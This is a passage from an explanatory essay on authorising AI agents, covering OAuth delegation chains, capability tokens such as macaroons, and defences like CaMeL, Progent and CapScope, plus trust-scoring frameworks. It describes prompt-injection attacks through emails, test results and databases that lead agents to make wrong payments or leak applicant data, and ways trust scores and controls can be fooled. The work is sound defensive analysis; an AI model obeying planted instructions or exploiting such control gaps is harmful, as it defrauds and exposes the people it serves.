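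Jones and colleagues leave the decision to the authorisation server's policy, so token exchange doesn't calculate this overlap itself. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, goes further and requires services to consider both the person's and the agent's identity when they decide on a request.

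A carelessly written request can also cover more than anyone intended. In token exchange, every permission in a request applies to every service in it. If the purchasing agent requests "read" and "write" for both the invoice archive and the supplier register, it is asking for permission to edit the register, even if it only needs to read it. The agent can avoid this by sending a separate request for each service.

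A strict overlap causes a problem when a specialist needs more access than the agent that calls it. The manufacturer might prefer that the purchasing agent never see account numbers and receive only a yes or no from the bank checker. But under the formula, the purchasing agent can't pass on the right to read bank details, because it doesn't have that right. The company would have to give the bank checker authority of its own to read the register, which departs from the principle that all authority comes from a person.

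### Tying the authority to one payment

The first token lasts an hour and covers any number of invoices. Kasselman and colleagues warn that an attacker who found such a token in a log could use it to start a new transaction for a larger amount.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a credential for a single job. When the payment system receives the agent's access token, it sends the token and the request details to an internal service. That service returns a signed transaction token that can include the finance manager's identity, the supplier and the amount. Each internal program that handles the payment checks this token and passes it on unchanged. The token lasts for minutes at most. If an intruder in one of those programs changes $4,000 to $40,000, the amount no longer matches the signed details. But if the agent requested the wrong payment, the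 transaction token protects those wrong details too.

For large payments, the company can ask the person again. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes an early draft for this, the Transaction Authorization Challenge. The payment system rejects the agent's first request and returns a signed description of the payment. The agent forwards this description to the authorisation server, which shows it to whoever has to approve it. After approval, the server issues a token for that exact payment, and the agent tries again. A hijacked agent can't describe an $88,000 transfer to the finance manager as a $400 one, because the description comes from the payment system and any change would invalidate the signature. Kasselman and colleagues likewise say that a click on "yes" in the agent's own window is not enough to authorise an action.

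Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the person's instructions as well. South explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that the user signs one mandate for the general instruction and another for the specific purchase. For tasks approved in advance, the agent can create the second mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the first. An investigator can compare the payment with these mandates, which would not be possible with a token containing only "pay invoices".

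### Chains that leave the company

These methods work best inside one company, where every service trusts the same authorisation server. According to South's white paper, existing standards can handle an agent that uses several tools within one organisation while its user is present, but they can't handle long-running work or work that crosses organisations.

Suppose the bank checker needs to ask the supplier's bank who owns the new account. The bank has no reason to accept the manufacturer's tokens. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution. The bank checker exchanges its token at the manufacturer's authorisation server for a short-lived grant addressed to the bank's server. The bank's server checks the grant and issues its own token, which the bank accepts. The bank then knows which person made the original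 request and that the manufacturer's server vouches for the chain. This works only if the bank already trusts the manufacturer's server.

Authority is harder to verify in a longer chain. If the bank's agent passes the question to an outside verification firm, the firm has to rely on the bank's account of what the manufacturer's server returned about the finance manager. The OpenID Foundation's response to NIST describes a four-hop chain in which the last service may see only that "Agent D" is making a request.

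Otsuka and colleagues give two reasons why no standard yet lets every service trace such a chain back to the person. No widely used token format contains a chain of grants that an outsider can verify cryptographically. Organisations also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions. The manufacturer may call a permission "read bank details" while the bank calls a similar one "verify account". A program can't reliably tell whether the second is narrower than the first, so it can't enforce the rule that authority must never widen.

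Privacy, however, is a reason to share less. DeCock describes a proposal for using transaction tokens across companies in which the sender's authorisation server removes internal details before sending anything to the other company. The manufacturer has good reason not to tell a bank how its finance systems fit together, but the more detail it removes, the less the bank can check for itself.

Several engineers have proposed ways to fill the gap. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, would add a field with a verifiable record of every delegation. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the simpler problem that existing systems record the actor inconsistently. In the bank check, for example, the purchasing agent appears in "client_id" in the first token and in "act" in the second. McGuinness would use "client_id" only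 for the registered software and always put the acting party in "act". Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, would adapt transaction tokens to agents. Capability tokens instead let the holder of a credential narrow its permissions without contacting a server.

Jeff Lombardo, who worked on the Kasselman draft, argues in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that the industry has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap, because the necessary parts already exist and work at enormous scale. This is persuasive for a single company but less so for a chain of several, because nobody has yet agreed on the format and vocabulary that such a chain needs. According to minutes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), Yaron Sheffer backed the draft at a June meeting but said that it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and that it was unclear how its authorisation parts fit together.

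### How far the standards have got

DeCock cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the IETF's OAuth group alone. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. A draft carries more weight once a working group adopts it, and still more once the IETF's steering group approves it.

| Proposal | Author | Status in the second half of 2026 |
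|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Jones and colleagues | proposed standard, published in 2020 |
| Chaining across domains | Schwenkschuster and colleagues | approved, and in the queue for final editing in August |
| Transaction tokens | Tulshibagwale and colleagues | working group consensus by August, with submission to the steering group planned for December |
| Agent identity management | Kasselman and colleagues | adopted by a working group, which replaced it with its own version by September |
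| Transaction tokens for agents | Raut | individual draft from May, with an expiry date of 23 November |
| Actor profile | McGuinness | individual draft from April, with an expiry date of 29 October |
| Verifiable delegation chain | Liu and colleagues | individual draft from March, with an expiry date of 18 September |

Proposals have less official standing the closer they come to solving the problem of several hops. A manufacturer can build the three-token bank check with a published standard today, but building on any of the individual drafts would be risky.

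In April, Otsuka and colleagues noted that the security section of the agent identity draft still contained only a "TODO". The July version mostly refers readers to the security advice in the standards it combines, but it adds some firm rules of its own. For example, the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model reveal them. Logs must also record the agent, the person it acted for, the action, the decision and any later withdrawal of access.

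### When the person leaves or logs off

If the finance manager resigns and IT disables her login, that doesn't necessarily stop the agent. Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first need not cancel the second. This hardly matters if the new token lasts one minute, but with a refresh token the agent might go on paying invoices in her name for months. The OpenID Foundation's members have seen companies store four-month tokens for agents.

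Stopping the agent may be wrong too, since the invoices still need paying on Monday. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that a service check the agent's authority at each use against the organisation's current record of who may do what, the same record that covers its human staff. The system then reserves the amount against the agent's limits and issues a credential that works once. The company could then use that record to transfer the grant to the next finance manager. A transferable grant suits a business better than authority tied to one person, and South also advises companies to plan for changes of ownership. But the new manager should have to accept the agent explicitly, because otherwise the company will hold her accountable for software she may never have heard of.

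An agent may also keep working after its principal's working day ends. South gives the example of an agent that spends several weeks preparing for a new employee's arrival, ordering equipment and enrolling the person in benefits. Tokens tied to somebody's login session can't cover this, so South recommends a durable identity that lets the agent authenticate independently. Such an identity is a more valuable target for an attacker. Recommending it is also a concession to the view that agents need some standing of their own, even if their authority still comes from a person.

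Transaction tokens have a similar problem, because a program can request one on a timer, in the name of a user it selects from information it already has. The log might then show the finance manager as the principal for a 3 a.m. payment she knew nothing about. Her name would prove that company policy let the program act for her, but not that she asked for the payment.

One remedy is to send an approval request to the user's phone through a protocol called CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), so that the agent can wait for an answer without a live session. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with the number of decisions agents make. In *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, McGuinness (2026) instead proposes carrying forward evidence of the earlier delegation, so that the user doesn't have to log in again. This is more convenient, but it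 provides no new evidence that the user still wants the work done.

### Several principals, or one with too much access

If one agent works for ten buyers, the company can issue a separate token for each request, so every payment is tied to one person. An agent with continuing access through several people need not lose all of it when one of them leaves. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that removes a single link and keeps a shared agent's access as long as another independent delegation path is valid.

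Shared output is harder to control. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer may see salaries, so the agent may look them up, and it could then reveal them to everyone in the channel. Every access check would have passed. To prevent this, the agent's answers would have to draw only on information that every reader of the channel may see. If U₁ to Uₙ are the sets of information open to each of the n readers, the agent may use only

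U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ

OAuth has no standard way to calculate this overlap, because its designers had one user in mind. In a large channel, the overlap may be too small for the agent to be useful. Limiting the agent to the overlap also doesn't settle conflicting instructions, such as when one buyer tells the agent to pay an invoice and another tells it to wait.

The remaining weakness is at the top of the chain. The finance manager may have access to payroll, tax records and every supplier contract, and she may click "allow" on a request that covers all of them. The overlap protects the company only if someone has set a separate limit for the agent. If IT copies her role to the agent to save time, P and A are the same, and the formula removes nothing.

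Asking her to approve each action isn't practical. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds, and having to approve each one would soon lead to the careless approvals that NIST warned about. South and colleagues suggest that users describe what they want in plain language and software turn it into precise rules. The finance manager might write "pay this month's invoices from existing suppliers, and stay out of payroll", and ordinary access controls would enforce those rules even if the agent later misunderstood her. But a model that does the translating can make mistakes, and Zhou and Zhang note that cryptography only stops later agents from expanding the permissions. If the first grant includes payroll by mistake, the bank checker may end up with access to salaries even if every token in the chain is valid.

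## Capability tokens that do not depend on trusting the agent

The finance manager's one-hour token lets the purchasing agent pay any invoice within its limit, so the company still has to decide how far to trust the agent during that hour. Supporters of capability tokens want that decision to matter less. A capability token names an action and a resource, and holding it gives the agent the right to perform that action on that resource. If the job is to pay one supplier 480 euros, the company issues a token that works only for that job.

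Their case rests on what a company can control. Let p be the chance that an agent misuses its authority during a task, and L the most the company can lose if it does. The expected loss is then at most

p × L

Ranking agents is a way of estimating p, the probability that an agent misbehaves, which depends on the model, the emails it reads and how hard somebody is trying to fool it. The company itself sets L, the most the agent can lose. An agent that can spend 500 euros loses at most 500 euros, even if it is certain to misbehave. An agent that can spend 50,000 euros has to misbehave less than 1% of the time for its expected loss to be lower than that.

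A tier also gives an agent authority it isn't using. An agent in the tier for paying invoices can still pay them while it is summarising a contract, and a malicious instruction in the contract can exploit that. Narrow authority limits the damage whatever causes the agent to misbehave. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) points out in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that a model fooled by an email and a model with a backdoor in its weights both act through a tool call, a structured request such as "pay this amount to this account", so a check on the call works equally well against both.

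### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The argument goes back to an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers let it write to any file there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

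The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file. The accident was possible because the compiler had ambient authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) uses this term for a system in which naming a resource is enough to act on it.

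The obvious repairs don't work. If the compiler checked for forbidden file names, someone would have to update it whenever the company added a sensitive file. Another repair, borrowed from delegation chains, is to allow only actions permitted to both the customer and the compiler. That would protect the billing file, but it would also stop the compiler from recording its statistics, because customers had no right to change the statistics file either. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

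Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The compiler would have its own capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file, and could not supply one for the billing file because he didn't have one.

The purchasing agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The company has given it authority to pay, and strangers supply some of the text that determines whom it pays. Limiting the agent to actions that both it and the finance manager are allowed to take doesn't protect against a malicious email, because both may pay invoices and the email's author isn't in the delegation chain.

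### From a 1966 paper to object capabilities

Habitat Chronicles (2017), a programmers' blog, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who gave each running computation a list of capabilities for the objects it could use. Hardy and his colleagues later built an operating system, KeyKOS, entirely on capabilities. Capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones that used access lists, though they had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage.

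Many engineers still regarded capabilities as just another way to store the same permissions as access lists. A company can write its permissions as a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource. An access list stores one column, while a capability list stores one row. Mark Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Jonathan Shapiro disputed this equivalence in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). The table shows which programs have access at one moment, but not how a program selects the permission it uses or how it can pass permissions on, which are the details that mattered at Tymshare. They also rejected claims that capability systems can't stop programs from spreading access and that they can't withdraw access once granted.

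Miller and his co-authors defended a version called object capabilities. In a programming language that follows this model, code can act only on objects to which it has a reference, and it can get a reference only by creating the object or receiving the reference from code that already has it. The language prevents forgery within a program, but cryptography must prevent it when a permission has to travel between machines.

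### How a macaroon works

Birgisson and colleagues introduced the macaroon in 2014 as a more careful version of the web cookie. It relies on a keyed hash, a function H(k, m) that turns a secret key k and a message m into a short string. Anyone with the key can recompute the string, but nobody without the key can feasibly produce the right string for a new message or work out the key from a string.

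Suppose the payment system has a secret key K, and at 10:30 the company wants the purchasing agent to pay supplier 118. The payment system hashes an identifier for the permission, then hashes each restriction using the previous result as the key:

s₀ = H(K, "payment permission 7312")

s₁ = H(s₀, "supplier is 118")

s₂ = H(s₁, "amount is at most 500 euros")

s₃ = H(s₂, "time is before 10:40")

The agent receives the identifier, the three restrictions in readable text, and s₃. It doesn't receive K or any of the earlier results. At 10:33 it sends the token with a request to pay 480 euros to supplier 118. The payment system repeats the four steps with K, confirms that it gets s₃, and checks the request against every restriction. If a malicious email has persuaded the agent to pay supplier 204 instead, the hash matches but the request breaks a restriction, so the payment system refuses it. If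 the agent changes "118" to "204" in the token, the hash no longer matches.

The agent can narrow the token further without contacting anyone. To let a helper pay only invoice 2291, it calculates

s₄ = H(s₃, "invoice is 2291")

and gives the helper the longer list of restrictions with s₄ in place of s₃. The helper can't remove the new restriction, because the shorter token needs s₃, and the helper would have to work back from s₄ to the key that produced it. Likewise, the agent can't remove the time limit without s₂. Adding "amount is at most 5,000 euros" would gain it nothing, since the 500-euro restriction still applies. If A is the set of requests that the bare permission allows, and Cᵢ is the set that meets restriction i, the token allows only

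A ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Attenuation is the rule that each grant may narrow authority but never widen it. An authorisation server has to apply this rule in a token exchange, whereas a macaroon enforces it cryptographically.

A program outside the agent's control has to add the first three restrictions, because an agent that received s₀ could pay anyone. The agent keeps its broader token after it makes a narrower one for the helper. The 500-euro limit applies to each request, so a hijacked agent could send the supplier 500 euros repeatedly until 10:40 unless the payment system records that permission 7312 has been used.

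### Biscuit and outside verification

A service needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone who has K can also create one. This is fine for a payment system that checks its own tokens. But if the manufacturer wanted a bank to check them, it would have to give the bank K, which would also let the bank forge them.

Biscuit, a later token format, uses public keys instead. The issuer signs the first block of the token with its private key. The block includes a fresh public key, and the holder receives the matching private key with the token. To add a restriction, the holder signs a new block with that private key, puts another fresh public key in the block, and passes on the new private key but not the old one. A recipient can't remove the last block without the old key. The bank can check the whole chain with the manufacturer's public key, but can't use that key to create new tokens.

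Each new block adds a signature and a key to a Biscuit, so it grows faster than a macaroon, which needs only one final hash. The signed blocks form a chain of grants that an outsider can verify, which OAuth tokens lack. Biscuit restrictions are written in a small logic language, so different services can evaluate them in the same way. But the services still need a shared vocabulary, because the bank has to know what "supplier 118" means.

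### Applying capabilities to AI agents

Common software for building agents doesn't yet work like this by default. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited public versions of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let a company choose which tools an agent has, but none checked by default whether the agent was allowed to use the particular values it gave those tools. In one demonstration, LangChain carried out a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, blocked the same request because the account wasn't on a list that the operator had approved.

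Even with a narrow token, an attacker might influence the values the agent fills in. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model processes outside text but has no tools.

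If the finance manager asks for supplier 118's latest invoice to be paid, the privileged model might write a program with these steps:

1. Fetch the latest email from supplier 118.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

A hidden instruction to forward the company's contracts has no effect, because the program contains no step that forwards anything. The email could still contain a false account number. Willison's earlier design, which also split the work between two models, had this weakness. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before step 3, the interpreter finds that the account number came from an email. If the company's rule allows payment only to accounts from its supplier register, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the finance manager.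 In CaMeL, these tags are called capabilities, although they describe data and are not tokens that the agent holds.

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, set a similar rule for every field of a permission. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report on them in a named code repository. The PDFs may supply the table contents but not the repository name. Their checker accepted no unsafe actions among 3,746 replayed events. When they treated all sources as equally trusted, it wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They have not yet tested it on live agents.

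Progent leaves the agent's design alone and checks its tool calls against a list of rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the first rules from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. For the invoice, the first rules might allow only a search for the supplier's emails. If the model then proposes permission to pay, a separate logic program compares the two sets of rules. When P is the set of calls the agent may make now and P′ is the proposed set, the change takes effect automatically only if

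P′ ⊆ P

Any other change needs approval. A fooled model can therefore propose a dangerous permission but can't grant it.

CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues built for coding agents, fixes the limits earlier. Before any agent opens a file, a model is given only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what permissions the job will need. Ordinary code turns this prediction into an upper limit that later text can't raise. Each agent then gets its own share of the permissions within that limit. In their example, one agent runs tests while another repairs the code. An attacker has planted instructions in the test results to change a security key in an ordinary source file. A single set of rules for the whole job would have to allow the change, since the repair involves editing source files. With CapScope, the agent that reads the test results can't edit anything.

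*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) is closer to the macaroon. It issues a signed token for each approved action, and a gateway checks the token before the tool runs. An agent may derive a token for another agent only if the action and resource stay the same, the call budget and expiry don't increase, and the number of further delegations allowed goes down. The paper's sample banking token lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. The gateway tracks the remaining budget, which prevents the repeated payments that a bare macaroon would allow.

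### Attacks stopped and work lost

Most of these designs have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading data that contains planted instructions. Agent Security Bench is a similar benchmark. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL by dividing AgentDojo's tasks among several cooperating agents.

| Design | Tester | Test | Successful attacks, before and after | Change in useful work |
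|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, without rules on data | Peters-Gill and colleagues | multi-agent AgentDojo, average of five models | 12.9% to 0.2% | down 21.6 points on a separate benchmark |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% to 1.0% | little or none |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 70.3% to 3.9% | little or none |
| CapScope | Bouras and colleagues | 75 code repairs, Qwen3.5-Flash | 47 to 3 | 72 repairs to 68 |
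| AgentCap | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | down 3.1 points |
| AgentCap | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | down 7.2 points |

The CapScope experiment most directly supports the view that an agent's character can matter less. With CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the planted instruction in 34 of the 75 runs, but succeeded in only three. A conventional list of forbidden actions hardly helped, as 46 attacks succeeded, and a single set of rules written for each job allowed 33. But the experiment covered only five small programs and one model, and the average run took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because the agent kept retrying refused actions.

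CaMeL's average hides a large difference between models. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had few successful attacks to prevent on the newest models in this benchmark, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might get through. It also reduced those models' useful work by less, an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest. But many companies will run cheaper models for routine work. In a comparison of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that low-cost ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for flagship models.

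Tests by other researchers found greater losses of useful work. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model to rewrite attacks repeatedly until they worked. A filter that had blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini let through 28% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it lost the most useful work on four of the five models. Progent let through 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% for an agent with no defence, and reduced useful work by up to seven points. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a loss of about 13 points for Progent with GPT-4o, because its rules often rejected legitimate values that the model hadn't anticipated. They were comparing Progent with their own system, but the result is consistent with the difficulty of writing rules before seeing the data.

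Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without its rules on data, so their results don't show how well it stops someone from changing the account number in a legitimate payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and colleagues, 2026) examined those rules. When they were off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. CaMeL blocked every attack once the rules were on, but the amount of useful work it did fell sharply.

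CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents cooperate. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. A modified version that sends instructions and data separately stopped every attack in their benchmark, but reduced useful work by another 3.2 points on average.

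### Who chooses the limits

Someone still has to decide that 500 euros to supplier 118 is the right permission, and in many of these systems a model makes the first proposal. Zhou and Zhang's CAPMAS, for example, puts permissions that a model selected into macaroons, which can't correct a bad choice.

Mellafe Zuvic would forbid a model from supplying any part of the policy, even in advance, because an attack that corrupts the payment could also corrupt the limit. CapScope makes a reasonable compromise by asking the model which permissions a job needs before the model has read anything an attacker is likely to have written. The model can still predict wrongly, and in two of CapScope's seven failed repairs it had left out a permission that the job needed. The three successful attacks involved either permissions that were too broad or planted text that influenced which permissions an agent received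 under the ceiling.

People can review the limits instead. In Progent's tests, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, and careful human review reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero. Willison is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

When a manufacturer pays invoices, it can often take a token's limits from the purchase order, which is a better source than a model or a busy manager. A buyer has already approved the supplier and price listed there, so an ordinary program can copy both into the token. This makes capability tokens particularly suitable for routine purchasing, as long as the agent can't create or edit purchase orders.

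Even simple limits can contain mistakes. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because the comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it. In a sample policy for AgentCap, an automatic check found two conflicting rules that prevented any agent from ever getting permission to delete a customer.

### Open-ended tasks and harm within the limits

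A specific request such as "Pay invoice 2291" is easier to turn into a token than an open-ended one such as "sort out our overdue accounts." Ma and colleagues found that attacks on undefended agents succeeded most often when the user left the choice of action to outside content. On GPT-4o-mini, 87.5% of attacks on such tasks succeeded, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more precisely specified kinds of task. Progent kept the success rate at or below 11% in every category. For many open-ended tasks, though, it did so by granting only permission to read, which isn't enough to settle an overdue account.

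Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL, running without its rules on data, to read a file and follow the instructions in it exactly. The planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool specified in the file. This did what the user asked, but it also gave control to whoever had written the file. CaMeL's separation of plans from data works only when the user has supplied enough of a plan.

Harm can also occur within a well-chosen limit. The example token would allow payment of a false 490-euro invoice sent from supplier 118's hacked mailbox. If the company pays a hundred invoices a day, small permitted payments can add up to a large loss. In the original tests of CaMeL, one of the two successful attacks was a payment that the user had told the agent to make based on a document. CaMeL's designers had excluded this kind of attack from the threats they meant to stop.

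Taking each value from the right source reduces this danger. If the account number must come from the supplier register and the amount from the purchase order, the false invoice can't change either. This doesn't help if the supplier is dishonest or someone has altered the register. Permission to run a program can also allow more than it appears to. Bouras and colleagues note that running a project's tests also runs code from the project, which may be malicious, so the company still needs to isolate the process.

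### Stolen tokens

A basic macaroon is a bearer token, so a thief who finds the example token at 10:33 can send supplier 118 up to 500 euros per request until it expires. Few thieves would have a use for that token, but one for reading confidential contracts would be valuable even if it lasted only ten minutes.

The issuer can prevent others from using a leaked token by adding a restriction that names the agent's public key. The payment system then accepts the token only if the caller signs the request with the matching private key. This brings back the need to establish the agent's identity. It also makes delegation harder, because the agent can't remove the restriction when it wants a helper to use the token. AgentCap makes delegation possible by having the first agent sign a new token, with the same or narrower permissions, for a named helper in the same session. CapScope keeps permissions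 in a table the model can't access, so the model has no token to leak. This works only where one program controls every tool call.

Tying a token to a key doesn't stop a hijacked agent from using its own token. AgentCap therefore also gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, and under its sample policy an agent can get a payment token only if its score is at least 0.8. An agent starts at 0.8, and one suspicious action lowers its score to 0.56. After that, it can't get a payment token even for a payment that meets all the other conditions.

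## Privilege earned through a track record

In AgentCap's sample policy, an agent loses the right to make payments after one suspicious action. Supporters of earned autonomy want good conduct to count too, so that an agent that works well under supervision can do more of the work alone.

Their case starts from the two simplest policies. One is for the manufacturer to have a person approve everything the purchasing agent does. If the agent handles a hundred invoices a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking takes five hours a day, so the company saves little time. The checks would also become less reliable over time because of the careless approvals NIST warned about. The other policy is to let the agent pay invoices from its first day, when nobody knows whether it can tell a duplicate invoice from a repeat order. Most companies want something in between and need a reason to choose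 one level of oversight over another.

Supervised work can give a company reason to trust an agent with more authority, and it takes little extra effort. While a person still approves each payment, every approval or correction is also a test result based on the company's own suppliers and invoices. The other approaches don't produce this evidence. An agent can have a valid identity, a sound delegation chain and a narrow token, and still be bad at matching invoices to orders. The token limits how much the company can lose, but a track record helps the company estimate how likely the agent is to misuse its authority. Companies already treat new buyers this way, starting them on a low spending limit and raising it after some months of good work.

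### From Intern to Principal

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), published in February by an industry body, sets out four levels that an agent moves up as it builds a track record. It names the levels after job titles to encourage companies to think of agents as digital employees.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Example | Minimum time before promotion |
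|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | read data, analyse it and report | oversee it continuously | summarising documents | 2 weeks |
| Junior | also recommend actions and prepare transactions | approve every action in advance | preparing purchase orders | 4 weeks |
| Senior | carry out approved kinds of action alone, within limits | receive a notice after each action | reordering stock | 8 weeks |
| Principal | run a whole domain alone and refer unusual cases to people | oversee strategy only | optimising a supply chain | top level |

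The purchasing agent would spend its first two weeks reading supplier emails and flagging problems. For the next four weeks, it would draft orders and payments for the finance manager to approve. It could then pay small invoices and notify her afterwards. It could run routine purchasing by itself after 14 weeks at the earliest.

Time at a level only makes an agent eligible. For each promotion it must also pass five gates:

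| Gate | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | availability above 99% | accuracy above 95%, availability above 99.5% | accuracy above 99%, availability above 99.9% |
| Security validation | vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | also a penetration test | also adversarial testing |
| Business value | success metrics, a baseline and stakeholders' agreement | also a calculation of return on investment | same as for Senior |
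| Incident record | no critical incidents | also completed root-cause analysis and verified fixes | same as for Senior |
| Governance sign-off | technical and business owners | also the security team | also the risk committee |

An agent needs a good record to be promoted, but the security team can still refuse to promote an accurate one. This makes the framework more cautious than the phrase "earned autonomy" suggests.

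Its accuracy figures are less reassuring, because a Senior agent that pays a hundred invoices a day with 95% accuracy makes about five mistakes a day, and nobody checks the payments in advance. Limits on each transaction keep those mistakes small, but that error rate would be too high for an accounts clerk.

How a company measures accuracy also matters. For the Junior level, the Cloud Security Alliance uses the share of recommendations that people accept, and it lists approval fatigue among the main risks. A tired reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading raises the agent's measured accuracy just when the company is deciding whether to stop reviewing. The manufacturer could guard against this by having a second person recheck a sample of approved payments.

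The timing of the security tests is also odd. A Senior agent already acts without asking first, but the framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal. If an agent reads strangers' emails and can pay invoices, the manufacturer should test its resistance to prompt injection before the agent makes its first unsupervised payment.

The alliance describes one case from practice, an unnamed healthcare IT team that had a near miss with an over-privileged automated workflow. The team kept its new agent read-only for two weeks, then let it propose fixes for another four. People approved more than 95% of the proposals without changes. The case is evidence that a team can run the supervised levels smoothly. Because the account ends before the agent had done anything on its own, it provides no evidence about how agents behave after promotion to Senior.

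The framework has since gained some standing. In June, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) made it part of the alliance's wider scheme for governing agents.

### What raises a score in Microsoft's toolkit

People decide on each promotion in the alliance's framework. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit instead calculates a score for each agent, from 0 to 1000, that changes with its behaviour. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), Microsoft's April launch announcement, justifies the score by arguing that a division into trusted and untrusted doesn't fit agents that are constantly changing.

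A week later, *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, set out the privileges that go with the score. They form four execution rings, named after a processor's privilege levels, where a lower number means more power.

| Ring | Score | Privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Ring 0 | 900 or more | full system access, including the power to change policies |
| Ring 1 | 700 to 899 | coordination of other agents and more powerful tools |
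| Ring 2 | 400 to 699 | standard tools within an assigned scope |
| Ring 3 | below 400 | reading only, in a sandbox |

A company can change both the thresholds and the number of rings.

*AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (Microsoft, 2026), a draft specification from May, explains how the score moves. It has five parts: policy compliance and security posture count for 25% each, output quality for 20%, and efficient use of resources and cooperation with other agents for 15% each. Each observed event produces a signal v, between 0 for bad and 1 for good, that affects one part. By default, a moving average gives the newest signal a weight of 0.1. If d is the current value of that part, on a scale from 0 to 1, the new value is

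d′ = 0.9d + 0.1v

The total score is 1000 times the weighted sum of the five parts.

Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* lists the events that affect an agent's trust. A completed task sends a perfect signal for both policy compliance and output quality. Staying within authorised resources raises the security posture score, and a successful handshake with another agent raises the cooperation score. A failed task lowers only the output quality score, because the agent may have followed every rule and still failed.

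Suppose the purchasing agent starts at 500, with each part at 0.5, and only its task results change the score. After 21 successful tasks in a row it reaches 700, the threshold for Ring 1. Task results alone can't take it past 725, because the other three parts stay at 0.5. If the agent instead fails half its tasks but breaks no policy, its score still rises and settles at around 625, because each success raises policy compliance towards 1 and failures don't lower it. A score that can rise while an agent fails half its tasks is weak evidence that the agent deserves more responsibility.

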